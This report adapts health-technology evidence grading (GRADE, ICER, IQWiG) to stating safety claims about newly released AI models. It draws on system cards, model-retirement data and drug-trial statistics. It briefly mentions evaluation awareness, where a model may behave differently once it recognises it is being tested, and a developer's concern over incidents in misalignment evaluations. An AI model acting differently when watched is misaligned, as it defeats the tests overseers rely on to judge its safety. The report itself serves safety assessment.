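# Stating confidence in the safety of newly released AI models without long-term data

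## What is known about a model on the day of its release

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes documents and code, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction. A developer releases a model by making it available to people outside the company, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other firms build the model into their own products. Several parties need to judge the model's safety by then. The developer must decide whether to release it, regulators whether to object, and a hospital or a school whether to buy it. None of them has a year of evidence from ordinary use, because the model is new.

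Medicine has a similar problem. New drugs go on sale after trials that are short compared with the years many patients will spend taking them. Health technology assessment, the formal review of a treatment's benefits, harms and often cost, informs decisions about whether to pay for it. Reviewers have to rely on the evidence available at that point. Their scales for grading evidence can be used for AI models with some adjustment.

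### What the developer has, and what it lacks

Before the public uses a model, everything known about it comes from pre-release evidence. Developers publish much of this evidence in a system card, a long report that accompanies the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests (reruns of attacks that had worked on earlier models), automated red-teaming (programs that attack the model in search of failures), tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope, and a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, the company added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on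 evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour.

Much of what is known about a new model at release also comes from the record of earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, bases part of its case for low risk on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying traits. Such reasoning is only as reliable as the earlier assessment. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

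Some developers also run a limited trial before general release. *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra went first to a restricted set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme, and planned to use the findings when releasing later models. Trials like these involve people using the model for real work, but a few security teams are a poor sample of the public, and most harms to users would take longer than a few days to appear.

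On the day of release, no developer can have post-deployment data, meaning observations of the model and its users after release. Such data can reveal problems that were not caught before deployment. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, as users adapt to the system and find unplanned uses for it. That mechanism is hard to dispute, though this is a position paper and does not measure how many behaviours emerge this way.

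### Three kinds of harm that testing can miss

A *rare harm* is very unlikely in any single use of a model but likely to occur over very many uses. If a model gives a dangerously wrong medicine dose in one conversation out of a million, a developer who tests ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about ten such answers daily.

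A *slow harm* happens to one person and appears only after months of use. For example, someone might talk to a chatbot every evening, find it easier than company, and by the following spring have stopped seeing friends. Each conversation may look kind and sensible on its own. Since October 2025, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour have addressed this risk by discouraging language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance.

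A *population-level harm* is visible only when someone compares many users or when the effects on them add up. For example, a model might give women slightly less ambitious career advice than men, which no single user could notice but a comparison of a hundred thousand users could reveal. Vadlamani and colleagues note that audits of such effects often have to follow a system over time.

Each of these harms requires different data to detect. Mass use exposes a rare harm quickly, perhaps within days if the developer is looking for it. A slow harm takes months to appear, however many people use the model. Detecting a population-level harm requires a deliberate comparison, and there may be nobody making one.

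### Why waiting does not close the gap

Releasing a model cautiously and collecting data for a year or two before stating confidence in its safety helps less than one might expect, because by then the developer has usually changed or withdrawn the model. The table gives lifetimes for some recent models, counted from the date in each model's version name, which can be slightly earlier than its release. The dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's corresponding page for its API, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and its release notes for the app.

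| Model and service | Version date | End of service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, API | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4, API | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, API | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, API | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5, API | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-5.1, API | November 2025 | April 2027 (scheduled) | 17 |
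| GPT-5, ChatGPT | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1, ChatGPT | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 |

A business that builds on one of these models can expect to have it for 12 to 17 months, while someone who uses the app can expect to have it for perhaps half a year or less. Resellers can withdraw a model even sooner. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list for customers of its AI platform, gave November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5, about four months after Anthropic released it. A model also stops being the newest long before it is withdrawn. Anthropic promises to keep each current model for at least a year, and the promised dates imply five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, roughly one every eight weeks.

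Lifetimes also seem to be getting shorter. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put the typical lifetime at 18 to 24 months in the past and 6 to 12 months now. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) instead measures how long researchers' use of a model stays above half its peak. Across 62 models and more than 108,000 papers, this period was 23% shorter with each later release year. The estimate excludes models whose use is still rising, which could make recent generations look more short-lived than they are, but the result held when Trišović varied the minimum age of the models.

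A provider may change a model after releasing it. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant during the first half of 2026 and kept each name. In January it accidentally lowered one of the settings that control how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a question, and it restored the setting in February. A researcher who measured that model's behaviour in late January measured a configuration OpenAI had never intended to offer. These changes appear in public notes, but Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues warn in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) that providers may also alter a model without announcing it.

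Wolfrath and colleagues collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model was retired before the paper was published or within two years afterward. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that named it came out after that. Across all the mentions, only 3% concerned a model that was already retired when the paper was published, but most of these papers report quick tests of a model on a task. A study that follows users for twelve months, then needs more months for analysis and peer review, would nearly always report on a model that its readers can no longer use.

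It is also hard to attribute harm to a particular model in a long-term study of users, because the model they use can change during the study. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued automatically with a successor. Someone who talked to ChatGPT every day from August 2025 to August 2026 probably used five or more models.

Waiting still gives rare harms time to appear and builds up a record for the predecessor model, the earlier model whose record serves as evidence about the new one. Models with downloadable weights partly avoid the lack of long-term data, since anyone who keeps a copy can keep studying it, but they made up only 12% of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues counted. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but concedes that in the meantime researchers lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies.

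### How drugs reach the market on short trials

Regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan share a guideline, ICH E1, on how many people should take a new drug before approval. The European version is the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995). The guideline covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, so it is a reasonable match for an AI model, which healthy people may use daily for years. It sets the total at about 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 of them taking the drug for six months and 100 for a full year.

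Under the guideline, trials of this size should clearly reveal side effects that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but need not characterise events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If none of the 100 patients followed for a year has a serious event, this gives reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%, because at a rate of exactly 3% the chance of seeing no case among 100 people would be about 5% (0.97 to the power of 100). The short durations are based on an empirical judgement that most side effects first occur within the first few months. The guideline includes the 100 one-year patients because some serious effects may appear only after six months, and it describes the choice of number as largely a matter of judgement.

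Practice falls somewhat short of this. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. Before approval, the median medicine had been given to 1,787 people, or to 333 if it was for a rare disease. Among 154 medicines for long-term use in more common diseases, public reports showed that 54% met the six-month standard and 73% met the twelve-month one. The true shares may well be higher, since the reports gave no six-month figure for 57 of the 154.

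In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events after approval, which affected 71 of the products, or 32%. Only 3 of the events were withdrawals. The others were 61 new or stronger boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years.

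Regulators very seldom had to take a product off the market, which is some reassurance for anyone who has to judge a new one early. But roughly one in three products approved on the usual evidence later turned out to have a risk serious enough for official action. These events were more frequent when the evidence was thinner or more hurried. They were about 2.2 times as frequent among products with accelerated approval, a faster route that accepts less complete data, and 1.9 times as frequent among those that the FDA approved close to its deadline.

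The 4.2-year delay is the most awkward figure for AI. Part of it must be the time regulators take to act, and a model with millions of users will reveal its rare harms much sooner than a drug does. But having more users doesn't make slow harms appear sooner. If a slow harm took four years to establish, Anthropic would have withdrawn the model about three years before then.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

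Evidence about an AI model starts to go out of date with the next update. Evidence about a drug accumulates, because the tablet a patient takes ten years after approval contains the same substance that was tested in the trials. This allowed Downing and colleagues to follow individual drugs for more than a decade.

A drug also has a defined use. Its label names a condition, a dose and a group of patients, so a trial can recruit people who fit, but general-purpose models have no such label. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what these systems can do depends on the context, how the user words a request and which tools someone connects to them, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse them. A test result therefore covers the uses the testers thought of, and it is often unclear what share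 of real use those represent.

A new AI model can also gain users much faster than a new drug. Doctors prescribe a drug patient by patient, so an unexpected reaction may surface while relatively few people are taking it. When OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the model the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. If a new default model has a fault, nearly all users are exposed to it at about the same time.

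Some of the differences between AI models and drugs favour AI. A developer can withdraw a faulty update for all users within a week, as OpenAI did with o4-mini, whereas a drug company can't take back doses that patients have swallowed. Testing is also cheaper for AI. The simulation for GPT-6 Astra had about 36 times as many tasks as the number of patients ICH E1 expects. This is a real advantage in finding rare harms, but it helps very little in finding slow ones, because simulated tasks don't involve following anyone for six months.

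## Writing down the claim that is to be rated

The claim that a model is "safe" leaves open which harm is meant, to whom and over what period. Very different evidence could therefore support it, such as a simulation with thousands of tasks or a six-month study of users. Two reviewers could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe, because one is thinking of replies that encourage self-harm and the other of loneliness. They can't rate the evidence until they settle what would count against the claim.

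Climate scientists have faced the same difficulty at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises keeping findings broad enough to match the evidence but not so broad that they become meaningless. "The model is safe" is too broad. "None of our 300,000 test conversations contained a harmful reply" may well be true, but it is too narrow, because it describes only a test and a buyer wants to know what will happen with next year's users.

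### The parts of a claim

*The Well-built Clinical Question* (Richardson, Wilson and colleagues, 1995) advised doctors to build a question from four parts: the patient or problem, the treatment or exposure, a comparison where one is relevant, and the outcomes of interest. One example is whether adults with acute sinusitis who take an antibiotic for 3 days are cured as often as those who take it for 10, with fewer side effects and lower costs. A doctor who writes the question this way knows which studies to look for. This form is usually called PICO, for population, intervention, comparison and outcome.

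PICO is also the starting point of GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a widely adopted system for rating the certainty of evidence. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) opens a seven-part summary of the system with guidance on formulating the question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "target PICO" for the question that reviewers want to answer, as distinct from the one the available studies examined. Health technology assessors can't pick a question to suit the studies, because patients and clinicians need an answer. The assessors therefore use the best available evidence, even if it fits the question badly, and consider lowering their rating for the poor fit.

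An AI developer should likewise write down its claim before looking at its test results. Otherwise, it would be tempted to claim only what the tests covered, and it would overlook harms that develop slowly.

For an AI model, the intervention needs the most care. The model's name is not enough to identify it, since OpenAI changed several models in early 2026 without renaming them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that could pose large-scale "systemic" risks. It asks developers to describe each version they offer, how the versions differ in safeguards and risks, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. It also asks for the foreseeable conditions in which the developer's justification would no longer hold. For example, a claim about a chat model with a self-harm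 filter might no longer hold if another company used the model through the API without the filter.

An AI claim needs a time horizon and a volume of use, but PICO has no separate place for either. In an invented example, a company is about to release a chat model and expects 10 million users and 1 billion conversations in the first year, or about 100 conversations per user. It wants to make one claim about a rare harm (A), one about a slow harm (B) and one about a population-level harm (C). In each claim, the intervention is the version on release day with all its safeguards switched on.

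| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | All conversations | Regular users | All users |
| Comparison | None | None | The same people without the model |
| Outcome | A reply encouraging self-harm | Emotional dependence on the model | A bad outcome that 5% of users have each year anyway |
| Threshold | At most 1 conversation in a million | At most 3% of regular users | A rise of less than 0.1 percentage point |
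| Time horizon | First year | After 12 months | One year |
| Evidence at release | 300,000 replayed conversations, none with such a reply | Six-month follow-up of 1,000 users of the predecessor model; 800 completed it, of whom 16 were dependent | None |

The evidence for Claim A comes from a deployment simulation, in which a developer reruns past users' conversations on an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. At the expected volume of use, Claim A's threshold allows up to 1,000 conversations a year in which the model encourages self-harm. Claim C's threshold corresponds to 10,000 additional people with the bad outcome.

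Claims A and B have no comparison, which is legitimate. In another example from Richardson and colleagues, about a 69-year-old retired teacher with heart failure, the question is only how long such patients survive on average and what distinguishes those who live longer or shorter.

Each outcome also needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way. The company has to define encouragement of self-harm and say who or what judges the replies. It has to name the questionnaire and the cutoff score it will use to classify a user as emotionally dependent, and say how often someone must use the model to count as a regular user. Otherwise it could satisfy Claim B by tightening the definition of dependence after seeing the answers.

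### Certainty about one side of a threshold

GRADE once defined certainty as confidence that an estimate was correct. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) redefined it as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a chosen range. This makes the reviewer's task more manageable, because rating Claim B only requires judging whether the true rate of dependence is above 3%, not whether it is 1.9% or 2.3%.

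The same evidence can therefore receive different ratings for different claims. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 6 to 52. If the smallest benefit that matters is 5 deaths prevented per 1,000, the whole interval is above that threshold, and reviewers do not lower the certainty rating for imprecision. If the threshold is 10, part of the interval falls below it, and reviewers lower the rating.

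The right threshold can also differ between buyers. Hultcrantz and colleagues discuss ticagrelor, a drug that may prevent one death a year among 100 typical heart attack patients. A rich country might pay for a slightly smaller benefit, so it could have high certainty that the drug clears its threshold. A poor country would have to give up more to pay for the drug and might require a 10% reduction in mortality. Given the same trials, it would have low certainty that the drug is worth buying, or even high certainty that it isn't. A psychiatric hospital might likewise insist on a much stricter version of Claim A than a software firm. If the developer doesn't publish the threshold with its rating, neither buyer can tell whether the rating applies to them.

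In the Core GRADE procedure, reviewers first choose a threshold, then rate their certainty that the true value is on the same side of it as the best estimate. In the follow-up for Claim B, 16 of 800 users (2%) were dependent, so the reviewers would rate their certainty that the true rate is at most 3%. If 40 had been dependent (5%), they would rate their certainty that the rate is above 3%. This rule prevents a developer from presenting good evidence of harm as weak evidence of safety. Guyatt and colleagues wrote it for differences between treatments, whereas Claims A and B concern rates, but it seems easy to apply to rates because it needs only a quantity and a threshold.

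Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and Guyatt and colleagues hold that it should reflect the values of patients or the public. A developer that sets its own thresholds has a reason to set them leniently. No authority has decided that 1,000 conversations a year encouraging self-harm are tolerable. Many people would say that none are, but a threshold of zero can't be used to rate evidence, because no amount of testing can show that something never happens. A developer that can't defend 1,000 should choose a smaller number and accept that its evidence will support the claim less well.

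To account for doubt, the EU's code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. GRADE instead keeps the threshold fixed and lowers the certainty. Both methods are reasonable, but a developer that used both for the same doubt would count it twice. GRADE's method is easier for an outsider to check because the size of the doubt stays visible.

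### Absolute claims and comparisons with a predecessor

Claims A and B are absolute, meaning that each states a maximum rate for a harm. The company could instead claim that its new model is no worse than the predecessor, much as Anthropic did for Opus 5. Comparisons are often easier to support at release. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful replies, it will probably miss about half of each model's, and the comparison may still be correct.

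A comparative claim can also reduce a developer's duties. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, developers must normally give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on the same risk. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of such a model may not have to publish summaries of its safety reports either. A mistake about the reference model could therefore carry over to the new model, with fewer outsiders able to notice it.

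A comparative claim's main weakness is that it leaves out the level of harm. If 8% of the predecessor's users became dependent, a new model with a rate of 8% would be no worse. The claim can also miss a gradual worsening. "No worse" needs a margin, because no study can show that two rates are exactly equal. Suppose the company tolerates an increase of half a percentage point at each release. A dependence rate that began at 2% could reach 4.5% after five releases, although the company had truthfully said each time that the new model was no worse than the last. With a new version every eight weeks or so, as with Claude Opus in 2026, that would take less than a year. Comparing every version with one fixed model would reveal the increase, and so would setting an absolute ceiling.

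Ratios can leave out even more information. *Core GRADE 2* points out that a treatment that halves a risk might lower it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, so GRADE judges importance by absolute differences. Similarly, if a company announced only "half as many harmful replies", readers wouldn't know how common harmful replies were before or after the change.

Absolute claims leave out what would have happened without the new model. If 1% of the predecessor's users were dependent, a new model with a rate of 2% would satisfy Claim B while doubling the harm. If the predecessor's rate was 6%, refusing to release a new model because its rate was 4% would keep people on a worse one. A developer that can support both kinds of claim should publish both.

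An absolute rate would be almost useless for Claim C. About 500,000 of the 10 million users will have the bad outcome even without the model, so a total of 510,000 would not look alarming. Only a comparison can show the extra 10,000. Claim C compares users' outcomes with those they would have had without the model, rather than with outcomes under the predecessor, because the predecessor may have caused the same increase.

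### Likelihood and certainty

A claim with a threshold still leaves two separate things to report. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, and certainty of evidence is how far the evidence can be trusted to support the claim. The IPCC's guidance has a scale for each. Its likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to ordinary words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
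| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale, which the IPCC calls confidence, has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities. GRADE's ratings are not probabilities either, so moderate certainty does not mean a 60% chance that the claim is true. Some safety cases, by contrast, do give their confidence as a number.

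Claim B shows how a low likelihood can rest on poor evidence. The best estimate is that 2% of regular users will become dependent, which the IPCC would call very unlikely for any one user. But the 2% comes from a study that tested a different model, covered half the period in the claim, and lost a fifth of its participants before the end. If another company had spent a full year following 50,000 users of the model it was selling and found 1,000 of them dependent, its estimate would also be 2%. A buyer who saw only the percentages would not know that the second estimate had far better evidence behind it.

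This also happens in climate science. In 2013 the IPCC gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C as the likely range for the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide, the same range as in 1990, although the research behind it had grown a great deal.

IPCC reports generally state a likelihood only when confidence in it is high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level. That convention would be risky for a new AI model, because the evidence will seldom be that strong. Readers might assume that "very unlikely" on its own rests on strong evidence when it was only a guess, so a developer should always state its confidence as well.

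The IPCC's words are also too coarse for rare harms. Its lowest category extends up to 1%, and 1% of a billion conversations is 10 million, or 10,000 times as many as Claim A allows. The guidance recommends numerical ranges where there is enough information and notes that readers may interpret the words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. Numbers can also mislead, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse to people than a 90% chance of surviving, so the guidance suggests giving both figures. For Claim A, the company could say that at least 999,999 conversations in a million will contain no encouragement of self-harm, and that up to 1,000 conversations a year may contain it.

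Claim C has no evidence behind it, so until somebody compares users with similar people who don't use the model, the company can only say that it does not know the likelihood. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because the phrase means a probability of 33 to 66%. "Unlikely" would be no better, even if it sounds modest, because it also states a probability.

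## How health technology assessment grades evidence

Once a claim has a threshold, somebody has to judge how far the evidence supports it. Organisations that advise health systems on new drugs routinely make such judgements and publish the scales they use. Many use GRADE. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses drugs in the United States, uses a matrix of letter ratings. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) sorts its findings into "proof", "indication" and "hint". The three scales cover much the same features of a study, but the same trial can get quite different ratings on each.

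### GRADE

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Guyatt and colleagues recommend standard wording for each. When certainty is high, reviewers write that a treatment has an important benefit. When it is moderate, they write that the treatment likely has one, and when it is low, that it may have one. When it is very low, they say only that they are very uncertain. The same wording applies to harms and to findings of little or no effect.

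The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high, and other studies of treatments start at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health, and that statistical adjustment may not remove all of this difference. Studies without a comparison group nearly always drop to very low.

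There is an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy found that, within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were admitted to hospital with intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforation. Both are rare in any given month among people who have not had the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence without a comparison group. The exception should also cover a chatbot's harmful replies, which can't occur without the chatbot. It would not cover depression among the chatbot's users, because people become depressed for many other reasons.

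From the starting level, reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the way researchers ran the studies may have pushed the results in one direction.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies do not match the claim in their patients, treatment, comparison or outcome.
- **Imprecision:** there is too little data to tell on which side of the threshold the true value lies.
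- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results may have remained unpublished.

To judge risk of bias, reviewers label each study as low or high risk. They then check how much the high-risk studies contribute to the meta-analysis, the calculation that pools studies into one estimate. If these studies carry more than roughly 55 to 65% of the weight, reviewers usually lower the rating. If the low-risk studies carry enough weight and their results clearly differ, reviewers use only those studies and do not lower the rating. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, six high-risk trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three low-risk trials, which had most of the patients, suggested 1 day. The reviewers used the 1-day estimate.

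The likely direction of the bias also matters, because a safety test that finds no harm is more convincing if it errs towards finding harm. In trials of primaquine, a malaria drug, doctors who knew that a patient was taking an extra drug would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. This should have exaggerated the side effects, but the trials did not find more of them with primaquine, so the reviewers did not lower the rating.

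Reviewers normally lower the rating by one level for imprecision, or by two if the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. That is enough to reduce the certainty from high to low, even if the trials have no other flaws.

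Publication bias is harder to judge because reviewers must guess at studies they can't see. One investigation compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with the published record. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and 3 others. If all the available trials are small and industry paid for most of them, reviewers may lower the rating even when they don't know of any unpublished study.

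Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies. They consider raising it by one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies one level. Reviewers consider two levels for a fivefold change, because hidden differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain an effect that large. A dose-response pattern, in which larger doses go with larger effects, can also justify an increase, though it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

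The criteria in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* require users to rate the evidence separately for every outcome that is critical or important to the decision, including undesirable ones. The same trial can provide good evidence on one outcome and poor evidence on another. If patients know which drug they are taking, their reports of pain may be unreliable, but the count of deaths will not be. Follow-up data on quality of life are also more likely to be missing than data on survival.

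### The ICER matrix

ICER grades a drug's benefits and harms together with a single letter. Its *2023 Value Assessment Framework* (2023) describes the letter as a joint judgement of the size of the drug's net health benefit (its benefits minus its harms, compared with an alternative) and how certain that estimate is.

The user's guide *ICER Evidence Rating Matrix* (Ollendorf and Pearson, 2017) describes how reviewers rate certainty about net benefit. Reviewers first decide whether their best estimate of the net benefit is negative, comparable, small or substantial. They then consider which of these categories the truth could reasonably fall into, a range the guide calls a "conceptual confidence interval". Certainty is high if the range covers only one category, moderate if it covers two or three, and low if the reviewers can't narrow it that far.

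The current definitions come from ICER's *Evidence Rating Matrix*:

| Rating | Name | Certainty | Net health benefit compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Superior | High | Substantial |
| B | Incremental | High | Small |
| C | Comparable | High | Comparable |
| D | Negative | High | Inferior |
| B+ | Incremental or better | Moderate | Small or substantial; almost certainly at least small |
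| C++ | Comparable or better | Moderate | Comparable, small or substantial; almost certainly not inferior |
| C+ | Comparable or incremental | Moderate | Comparable or small; almost certainly not inferior |
| C- | Comparable or inferior | Moderate | Comparable or inferior; almost certainly not better |
| P/I | Promising but inconclusive | Moderate | Small or substantial, with a small likelihood of being negative |
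| I | Insufficient | Low | Any |

The letters have changed a little over time. In the 2017 guide, C+ had the meaning that C++ has now.

P/I and I are easy to confuse, because in both cases the evidence is too weak to exclude net harm. With P/I, the reviewers have a favourable best estimate and think the drug is unlikely to turn out worse than the alternative. With I, the evidence has such serious gaps that they can't give a firm estimate, or can't exclude any of the four categories. Ollendorf and Pearson suggest asking how likely further evidence is to show net harm. Certainty can still be moderate if the likelihood is small, but otherwise the drug gets an I.

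A P/I ("promising but inconclusive") rating is common for newly approved drugs that did better than a placebo or the usual treatment in trials but lack robust safety evidence from everyday practice. An I rating is more typical of drugs that regulators approved by an accelerated route on studies without a comparison group. A new AI model may fit either rating. If its predecessor has a good record and the tests are favourable, P/I could be a fair description, but the developer would need some evidence that serious harm is unlikely, not just enthusiasm about the model's abilities.

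ICER's reviewers consider roughly the same features as GRADE users, including bias, consistency, directness and precision, but they don't combine them with a formula. Ollendorf and Pearson argue that a formula could produce the wrong answer. For example, 50 studies without comparison groups would each be weak evidence, but if they covered many hospitals and kinds of patient and all found nearly the same result, reviewers might reasonably be very certain of it.

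### Proof, indication and hint

IQWiG's *General Methods* (version 8.0, December 2025) is closer to a lookup table. For each outcome, IQWiG concludes that there is proof, an indication or a hint of a benefit or harm (from strongest to weakest), or none of these.

The conclusion depends on the quality of the studies, their number and whether they agree. Results from a randomised study have high quality if the risk of bias is low and moderate quality if it is high. Results from a non-randomised comparison have low quality. IQWiG also generally requires a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. When all the studies have the same quality, the usual conclusions are as follows:

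| Quality of the results | One significant study | Several studies, significant when pooled | Several studies that can't be pooled, clear agreement | Several studies that can't be pooled, moderate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Indication | Proof | Proof | Indication |
| Moderate | Hint | Indication | Indication | Hint |
| Low | None | Hint | Hint | None |

The last two columns apply when the studies are too different, or too few, for a pooled estimate to be meaningful. Two such studies agree clearly if both find a significant effect in the same direction. With three, agreement is clear if all three results are significant and usually moderate if only two are. IQWiG draws no conclusion if the studies don't agree well enough to support one.

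IQWiG usually counts one good randomised trial as only an indication, because proof requires confirmation by an independent study. A single trial can count as proof in exceptional cases. As a guide, it should have about 1,000 patients in each group and at least 10 centres. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment had no effect, must be below 0.001. Results must be consistent across subgroups, such as the different centres, and IQWiG must have the full study report and these subgroup analyses for all relevant outcomes.

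These conditions provide much of the assurance that a second trial would. Similar results across many centres make it less likely that the effect comes from something peculiar to one hospital. The limit on the p-value is about as strict as requiring two ordinary trials. If a drug does nothing, a trial with the usual 5% limit has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the drug's favour, so two such trials would both do so about once in 1,600 attempts. A single trial would produce a favourable result with a p-value below 0.001 about once in 2,000.

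Adding weaker studies to strong ones can sometimes strengthen IQWiG's conclusion but can't weaken it. Assessors may also depart from the table, lowering the certainty if a study has serious design flaws or measured a stand-in for the outcome that matters to patients, and raising it if the effect is very large. If a manufacturer withholds important study reports, IQWiG usually draws no overall conclusion. For long-term treatments, it prefers studies that last several years.

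For new drugs, IQWiG reports the size of any added benefit separately from how certain the finding is. It might find a hint of a major benefit or proof of a minor one, and readers could easily confuse the two if the report gave a single score.

### One drug on all three scales

Suppose a company has developed a tablet to prevent migraine. Its only trial was randomised, took place at 12 hospitals and had a low risk of bias. For six months, 600 people took the new tablet and 600 took an older one. The number of migraine days fell by at least half for 300 people (50%) on the new tablet and 240 (40%) on the older one. Three people on the new tablet had a serious liver injury, compared with one on the older tablet. The assessors regard a difference of 3 percentage points in migraine relief, or 2 cases per 1,000 in liver injury, as important.

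A reviewer using GRADE would rate the two outcomes separately. The improvement in migraine relief is 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 16, which is entirely above the threshold. The reviewer has no reason to lower the rating, so certainty is high. For liver injury, the best estimate is about 3 more cases per 1,000, but the interval runs from about 5 fewer to 13 more. That range includes both an important harm and an important benefit, so the reviewer lowers the rating two levels, to low. The reviewer would write that the tablet may cause an important increase in serious liver injury.

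An ICER reviewer would have to weigh migraine relief against liver injury. The best estimate might be a small net benefit. But if the tablet caused 13 more serious liver injuries per 1,000 people, many patients would prefer the older one. A reviewer who thought that injury rate unlikely would choose P/I, and a more worried colleague might choose I.

IQWiG would find an indication of greater benefit. The p-value is about 0.0005, low enough for a single trial to count as proof, but the groups are well short of 1,000 people. A second trial of the same quality with a similar result would raise the conclusion to proof. For liver injury, the difference is far from statistically significant, so IQWiG wouldn't find even a hint of greater harm.

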